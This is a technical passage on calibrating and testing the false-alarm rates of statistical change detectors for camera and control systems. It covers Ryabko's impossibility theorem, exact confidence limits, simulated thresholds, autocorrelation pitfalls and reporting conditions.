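The next table compares these methods' provable guarantees for the sticky flag at an ARL of a million frames, when bursts start twice as often as before.

| Detector | What the engineer must know | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev–Roberts with fair bets | Limits on the transition probabilities | About 1,900 frames |
| Two-state Markov e-detector | That the flag is a two-state chain | About 1,900 frames by formula, probably more in practice |
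| Kernel CUSUM, separate blocks | R and λ | Needs blocks of more than 8,700 frames |
| Kernel CUSUM, sliding window | ℓ and λ | More than 86,000 frames |

The constants for the flag and the steering loop came from complete models of both. An engineer with such a model can write down fair bets directly and get a much better guarantee, so the constants are available mainly in cases where a better method exists. For a camera stream without a model, the constants would have to be estimated from data, and the lower bound that Hsu and colleagues proved for mixing times makes that impractical when rare conditions matter. The kernel and neural detectors are still reasonable choices for sensitivity, but their thresholds need another basis, such as whole episodes or long normal runs.

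### No test works for every stationary stream

Ryabko (2008), in *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, proved that, in a precise sense, no method can drop these constants and assume only that normal data are stationary and ergodic, which means that long-run averages converge to the true probabilities.

Two streams of zeros and ones are generated independently of each other, one representing the reference log and the other new operation. A procedure sees the first n values of each and answers 0 for "same process" or 1 for "different processes". Ryabko calls it asymptotically correct for a class of processes if, for every pair in the class, the expected answer converges to the right one as n grows. This requirement is weak because it sets no bound on the error probability at any given n. Even so, no procedure meets it for the class of B-processes, which are the stationary streams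 that finite-memory Markov chains can approximate in a certain distance. B-processes are all stationary and ergodic, so no procedure meets it for the larger class of stationary ergodic processes either.

For any given test, the proof builds a stream on which that test fails. At each step, a hidden counter usually returns to zero and otherwise goes up by one. Process D always emits 1. Process U emits 1 while the counter is low and 0 when it is high. D and U differ, so a correct test must return "different" almost every time once it has enough data, say by step t.

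Ryabko then combines D and U into a single process with a hidden switch. The switch is set at random to D or U, and the process behaves accordingly until the counter reaches a level too high to reach from zero within t steps. In two independent runs, the settings differ half the time. When they do, the data up to step t are almost exactly what D and U would produce, so the test outputs "different" in about half of all cases, although the same process generated both streams. Ryabko repeats the construction with increasingly long regimes, so the test's expected output keeps oscillating and never converges.

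Even in a single round, no test can both keep its false-alarm rate at 5% and eventually detect every difference, as engineers might want. The switch represents weather that lasts longer than the log. If a June log and December operation come from one stationary climate, a test sensitive enough to detect any lasting difference will also detect the change of season.

The combined process is also a hidden Markov model. It eventually forgets its past, so results like those of Zhang and colleagues can cover it, but the time this takes can be made arbitrarily long. No single block length works for all such processes, so their theorem has to include R and λ. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) links Ryabko's result to the related fact that frequencies in a stationary ergodic stream can converge arbitrarily slowly. Without a further assumption, we cannot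 tell from a log of any length how close the observed share of unusual frames is to the true one.

Ryabko notes that, despite the theorem, consistent methods exist for estimating where a change occurred in a stationary ergodic stream and for deciding which of two sampled processes produced a third sample. An engineer who already knows that a camera mount slipped can therefore search the log for when it happened, which is an easier problem than deciding whether anything happened at all.

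The theorem rules out combining a low false-alarm rate on every stationary stream with eventual detection of every shift. A valid false-alarm rate alone is still possible, since a monitor that never raises an alarm achieves one. A supplier who advertises a shift test for correlated data "without assumptions" has therefore either restricted the normal streams on which the false-alarm rate holds or accepted that the test will never detect some shifts, and the buyer needs to find out which.

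## Check the false-alarm rate on the system itself

Every false-alarm guarantee described so far depends on an assumption about normal data that may be wrong. The engineer can measure the false-alarm rate directly, with less theory, by running the system under normal conditions with the monitor on and counting the alarms.

### Run the complete loop and count runs

1. Write down the null hypothesis, the unit of counting (for example, one taxi run) and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.
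2. Freeze the controller, the monitor and the threshold.
3. Fix the number of test runs in advance.
4. Run the complete loop, controller and monitor included, from fresh starts under conditions that match the null hypothesis. Leave out any run that helped to train the score or set the threshold.
5. Count the runs with at least one alarm, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate.

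Replaying old logs through the monitor takes fewer resources than running the system again, but it gives a fair count of first alarms only if the current controller produced the logs. A different controller would have steered the aircraft to other positions, where the camera would have recorded other images.

A run counts as one trial, even if it raises forty alarms. At some settings, the emergency-braking monitor raised no alarm in its 108 normal runs. These runs provide at most 108 independent trials, so it would be wrong to treat their roughly 15,000 windows as independent and conclude that the false-alarm rate is below 0.02% per window. If all the runs on one day have to count as a single trial because they share the same weather, a test with 299 trials takes most of a year. An engineer can run most of the trials in a simulator that draws new weather for every run, and use a few dozen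 real runs on different days to check the simulator.

### Put an exact limit on the count

For k alarms in N independent runs, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer alarms would have a probability of 5%. With no alarms, this means (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which is close to 3/N. For the 108 braking runs, this gives the 2.7% limit quoted earlier. The taxiing monitor's two false alarms in 300 trials give a two-sided 95% interval from about 0.1% to 2.4%, which extends well to either side of the promised 1%.

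*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the exact limit as a safe default for yes-or-no outcomes. Approximations can fail at the low rates that matter here. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) avoids one approximation, the Wilson interval, because it can be too narrow near 0 or 1. For example, the one-sided Wilson limit for no alarms in 108 runs is 2.4%. If the true rate were just above 2.4%, 6.9% of 108-run tests would have no alarms and so give a limit below the true rate. This should happen in at most 5% of tests.

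The next table shows how many runs it takes to support a 1% limit at 95% confidence and how often a good monitor would pass.

| Alarms allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A monitor's true false-alarm rate must be well below the stated rate for it to pass reliably. For example, a monitor whose threshold is the highest test statistic from 299 calibration runs has only a 50% chance of getting through 299 test runs without an alarm.

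The engineer has to choose a row before testing starts. Someone who begins with 299 runs, extends the test to 473 after one alarm and then to 628 after a second would approve a monitor with a true rate of exactly 1% about 9% of the time, instead of 5%.

The limit covers only the mix of conditions in the test. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same exact limit, applied to failures, to certify learned controllers, and calculates it for stated levels of noise. If an engineer spreads 300 alarm-free runs evenly over four kinds of weather, the limit for any one of them is 3.9%. To promise 1% for each kind, the engineer needs 299 alarm-free runs in each, or 1,196 in total.

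For a monitor that runs continuously, the engineer can test the ARL instead. Larsen and colleagues give an interval for the ARL based on N waits for a false alarm with an average of x̄:

2Nx̄/χ²(97.5%) < ARL < 2Nx̄/χ²(2.5%),

where the two χ² values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom. Ten waits that average 10 hours are compatible with an ARL anywhere from 5.9 to 20.9 hours. With no alarms at all, the 95% lower limit on the ARL is about a third of the test time, so supporting an ARL of a million frames (13.9 hours) takes about 42 hours without an alarm. Both calculations assume that false alarms arrive independently at a constant rate, so they do not apply if the alarms cluster.

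### Set the threshold by simulation

Simulation can set the threshold as well as test it. *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package that does this for online change detectors. To limit the chance of a false alarm within n observations to 5%, the package simulates many normal streams of length n, runs the detector on each and records the highest score. The threshold is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed.

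For a target ARL, each simulated stream is as long as the ARL, and the threshold is the value that 63% of the streams' maxima exceed. This is because, if the waits for an alarm are exponentially distributed, a stream of that length has a 37% (1/e) chance of ending without one. Moen and colleagues set thresholds for ARLs of 10, 100 and 1,000 from 20,000 simulated streams each, then measured the ARLs on 100,000 new streams. All three were close to their targets, even though the waits were visibly not exponential for the target of 10.

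The simulation has to include everything the detector does. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, calibrated five detectors at a nominal 5% for a change at one fixed time, and their false-alarm rates were 4.2% to 5.7%. Using the same thresholds to search over 73 possible change times raised the rates to between 30% and 51%. Simulating the whole search brought them back to between 4.1% and 6.1%.

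#### A limit within a moving window

A hospital or an operator may care more about false alarms in any given fortnight than in the first n observations. In *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) limit the chance of at least one false alarm within a moving window of Δ days. Their detector computes a p-value every day, and low values suggest a change. They simulate many datasets without a change, each with a run-in period followed by Δ days of monitoring, and record the lowest p-value during monitoring. For a 20% chance of a false alarm per window, the cutoff is the 20th percentile of these minima.

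The next table gives their results for one variable, a 14-day window and a target false-alarm rate of 20% over the window. The last column is for a shift of one standard deviation at the start of the window. Bonferroni's method divides the 20% by 14 to get the daily level, while Šidák's sets that level so that 14 independent tests would have a 20% chance of at least one false alarm.

| Cutoff | False alarm within 14 days | Shift detected within 14 days |
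|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 22% | 57% |
| 5% every day | 31% | 64% |
| Bonferroni | 11% | 45% |
| Šidák | 12% | 47% |

Bonferroni's and Šidák's cutoffs are too strict because successive tests reuse most of the same data. The simulation accounts for this overlap automatically. Each simulated dataset covers only the first window after the run-in. However, lengthening the run-in from 30 to 100 days hardly changed the cutoff, which suggests that later windows behave similarly.

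However, the simulated observations were independent from day to day. Martin and colleagues also applied the method to movement data from the smartphones of 40 young people, with a target false-alarm rate of 20% per week. To set the cutoff for that target, they reproduced the correlations between variables, but they don't describe reproducing any correlation between days. The monitor raised 86 alarms in 34 of the participants. Nobody recorded when the participants' behaviour changed, so the number of false alarms is unknown. If moods or routines persist for several days, the true false-alarm rate could be well above 20% per week.

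#### A limit at each step

*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) tests simulated thresholds on 8,000 new normal streams. At each step, close to 0.1% of the streams exceeded the threshold, as intended. But at 0.1% per step, the share of streams that raised at least one alarm over 200 steps could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

### What the wrong autocorrelation does to a threshold

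If the simulated stream is less persistent than the real one, the threshold is too low. Suppose the simulated score has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8 per frame and the real score has one of 0.9. For the log-likelihood CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation, the Brownian approximation gives a simulated threshold of about 98 for an ARL of a million frames. On the real stream, that threshold gives an ARL of about 6,500 frames, or five and a half minutes instead of 13.9 hours. If the two coefficients were swapped, the threshold would be about 193. False alarms would practically disappear, but the detection delay would rise from about 200 frames to about 390.

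Shuffling a log has the same effect as simulating independent data. Song tested for a change in the mean of 120 observations with a coefficient of 0.5, using thresholds from shuffled data. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raised a false alarm in 48.8% of normal sequences. Shuffling blocks of 5 observations lowered the rate to 10.4%, and blocks of 20 lowered it to 4.5%. The longer blocks also reduced the chance of detecting a shift of 0.85 standard deviations from 70% to 22%, because a sequence of 120 observations contains only six blocks of 20.

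Shuffling can cause false alarms even when a series' values are uncorrelated, if they swing more widely at some times than at others. In *DOMIC* (2026), shuffling gave false alarms on 8.5% of such series and on 24.5% of autoregressive series. Block shuffling reduced both rates to between 3.5% and 5%.

Software defaults need checking too. When an engineer has a normal log but no simulator, Moen and colleagues' package can build artificial streams by resampling blocks of the log. The default block length is the cube root of the log's length. An hour of video has 72,000 frames, so the default is 41 frames, or about two seconds. In the steering loop with a gain of 0.1, positions stay correlated for much longer, so a nominal 5% test on a long average would have a true false-alarm rate of about 53%.

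Image simulators can leave out the motion. *Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics* (2026) sets its threshold by generating normal images until the monitor raises an alarm and averaging many such run lengths. It then adjusts the threshold until the average matches the target. Each simulated image combines an estimated normal image with random measurement variation. This can suit a fixed camera that inspects similar products. For a taxiing aircraft, however, frames simulated with independent noise would lack the slow changes in position and light that cause most of the dependence.

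An engineer can check a simulator by comparing its autocorrelation time and the variance of its long averages with those of real logs. Comparing the maximum score of each run is more direct. If the simulator is right, each real run has an even chance of exceeding the median simulated maximum, and 15 or more of 20 real runs would exceed it only 2% of the time. If that many do, the simulated threshold is probably too low.

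### Test at the inspection rate that the operator will use

A rule that meets its false-alarm rate when checked once can far exceed that rate when a computer checks it after every observation. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTwin*, measured this for a closed-loop system that manages a mobile network. The system keeps a digital twin, a simulation that it continually adjusts to match the real network, and tries out control actions in the twin before applying them. A shift test monitors the gap between the twin and the network. Each alarm makes the system rebuild the twin, so a false alarm wastes minutes.

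The test is an e-process that accumulates evidence, by multiplication, for several possible sizes of shift. The next table compares it with an ordinary z-test and a confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. Each was set to allow a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table shows the chance of at least one alarm in 5,000 samples without drift.

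| Inspection | E-process | Confidence sequence | Ordinary z-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every sample | 2.3% | 3.5% | 51.2% |
| Every 10 samples | 0.9% | 3.1% | 40.3% |
| Every 100 samples | 0.3% | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| At doubling intervals | 1.1% | 1.0% | 33.0% |
| Once, at the end | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.8% |

The z-test stays within its false-alarm budget only in the last row. The other two tests stay within budget under every schedule, but this does not show that they tolerate autocorrelation, because Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the 5,000 samples were correlated. Their proof requires that the standardized gap average at most zero, given everything observed so far, and that large upward jumps be limited. The first condition fails if large gaps tend to follow large gaps. For an autoregressive gap and a small assumed shift, the Brownian approximation implies that autocorrelation increases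 the chance of ever raising a false alarm from α to about α^(1/T), where T is the autocorrelation time. A 5% chance then becomes 37% with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, and 85% with a coefficient of 0.9.

The guarantee also restarts each time the system rebuilds the twin. With a 5% budget and 20 rebuilds, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 64%. Zhang and colleagues normally use a budget of 0.1%, which limits that chance to 2%.

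They also ran the loop against a separate 5G software stack, with twelve ten-minute runs under steady conditions and eight in which the traffic changed partway through. Even if none of the twelve steady runs had a false alarm, that would only put an upper limit of 22% on the false-alarm rate per run. One alarm in the changing runs matched no scripted change and could easily have been recorded as false, but the raw counters showed that a traffic source had failed.

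### Check whether an alarm without a fault is really false

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, give a clearer example of how the label "false alarm" can be misleading. They evaluated a simulated decision policy under three levels of demand, refitting it for each one. A shift detector with a fixed reference raised an alarm on 29 of 45 fault-free batches of data, an apparent false-alarm rate of 64%.

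The reference came from the middle level of demand, and the alarms divided as follows:

| Demand level | Matches the reference | Batches with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 15 of 15 |
| 7 | Yes | 0 of 15 |
| 9 | No | 14 of 15 |

All 29 alarms came from data that differed from the reference, so none is false if the null hypothesis is "demand is at level 7". If the null hypothesis is "there is no fault", all 29 are false and the detector needs a reference that covers all three levels. Only the 15 batches that matched the reference provide evidence about the false-alarm rate under the first hypothesis. None of them raised an alarm, so if they are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 18%.

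Zhu and Chang also measured a different kind of false positive, which is how often their fault test would report a fault in a healthy component. They set the highest acceptable rate at 20% in advance and found no false reports in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. The whole experiment simulated 3,456,000 episodes, but they counted components because each component's result drew on many episodes. Counting every combination of component and demand level would have given 0 in 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but those combinations share the same 20 components.

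They also did not score a component when the policy's own behaviour produced too little data about it, which excluded 17 of the 72 combinations from the start. An engineer testing a taxiing monitor faces the same problem. If the controller never took the aircraft near an intersection during the test, zero alarms is no evidence about intersections, and the results should list that condition as untested.

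### Signs of uncorrected dependence

**Alarms come in clusters.** If false alarms are independent, about 10% of the waits between them are shorter than a tenth of the average wait. A much larger share suggests dependence. Overlapping windows produce clusters even on independent data, so the engineer should merge alarms that share observations before measuring the waits. When Moen and colleagues monitored the sound of a building's ventilation system, their detector caught each switch between on and off but also raised repeated alarms at smaller changes while the system stayed on. They suggest filtering out these alarms by the size of the change. Before doing this in a safety monitor, the engineer should find out whether the sound changed or the resampled blocks were too short to include its normal variation.

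**The false-alarm rate depends on the frame rate.** If frames are independent, dropping every second one doubles the time between a CUSUM's false alarms, because the detector processes half as many frames. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.5 and the threshold is 13.8, dropping every second frame would lengthen that time from about a minute to nearly an hour.

**The rate changes after retuning.** With a steering gain of 0.1, the uncorrected 5% test on 100 one-second readings has a false-alarm rate of 64%. Raising the gain to 0.2 lowers the rate to 50%, even if the engineer updates the standard deviation. A test that allowed for the correlation would return to a 5% rate after recalibration.

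To confirm a suspicion, the engineer can run the monitor on a normal log twice, once in the original order and once shuffled. If the alarms disappear after shuffling, they came from the order of the frames, through either autocorrelation or a slow drift. Passing all these checks does not rule out dependence that lasts longer than the log.

### What to report

A false-alarm figure means little without the conditions attached to it. The right-hand column below is an invented example for a taxiing monitor.

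| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Controller version 3; daylight, clear or overcast; no sensor fault |
| Unit | One 100-metre taxi run |
| Horizon | From the start of a run to its end |
| Dependence assumption | Runs are exchangeable if their weather is drawn independently; any dependence within a run |
| Calibration data | Largest score from each of 3,000 simulated runs; the threshold is the highest |
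| Test result | No alarms in 299 other simulated runs (limit 1.0%) or in 20 real runs on 20 days (limit 13.9%) |
| Untested conditions | Intersections, rain, dusk |
| After an alarm | The aircraft stops, and the figure does not cover the rest of the run |
| After a controller update | The figure lapses until the engineer repeats the calibration and the test |

The row for what happens after an alarm needs care, because a restart can leave a gap in monitoring or make a fault part of the reference. Moen and colleagues discard all earlier data at each alarm, so their method can miss a second change soon after the first. Martin and colleagues begin a new 14-day run-in and raise no alarms until it ends. Zhu and Chang treat an alarm as a request to rebuild the reference, but they tested that step only with the original data, so they have no evidence that a rebuilt reference works. If a slipped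 camera mount causes the alarm and the new reference is built from that camera's images, the fault becomes part of the null hypothesis. An engineer should therefore find the cause of an alarm before recalibrating the monitor.
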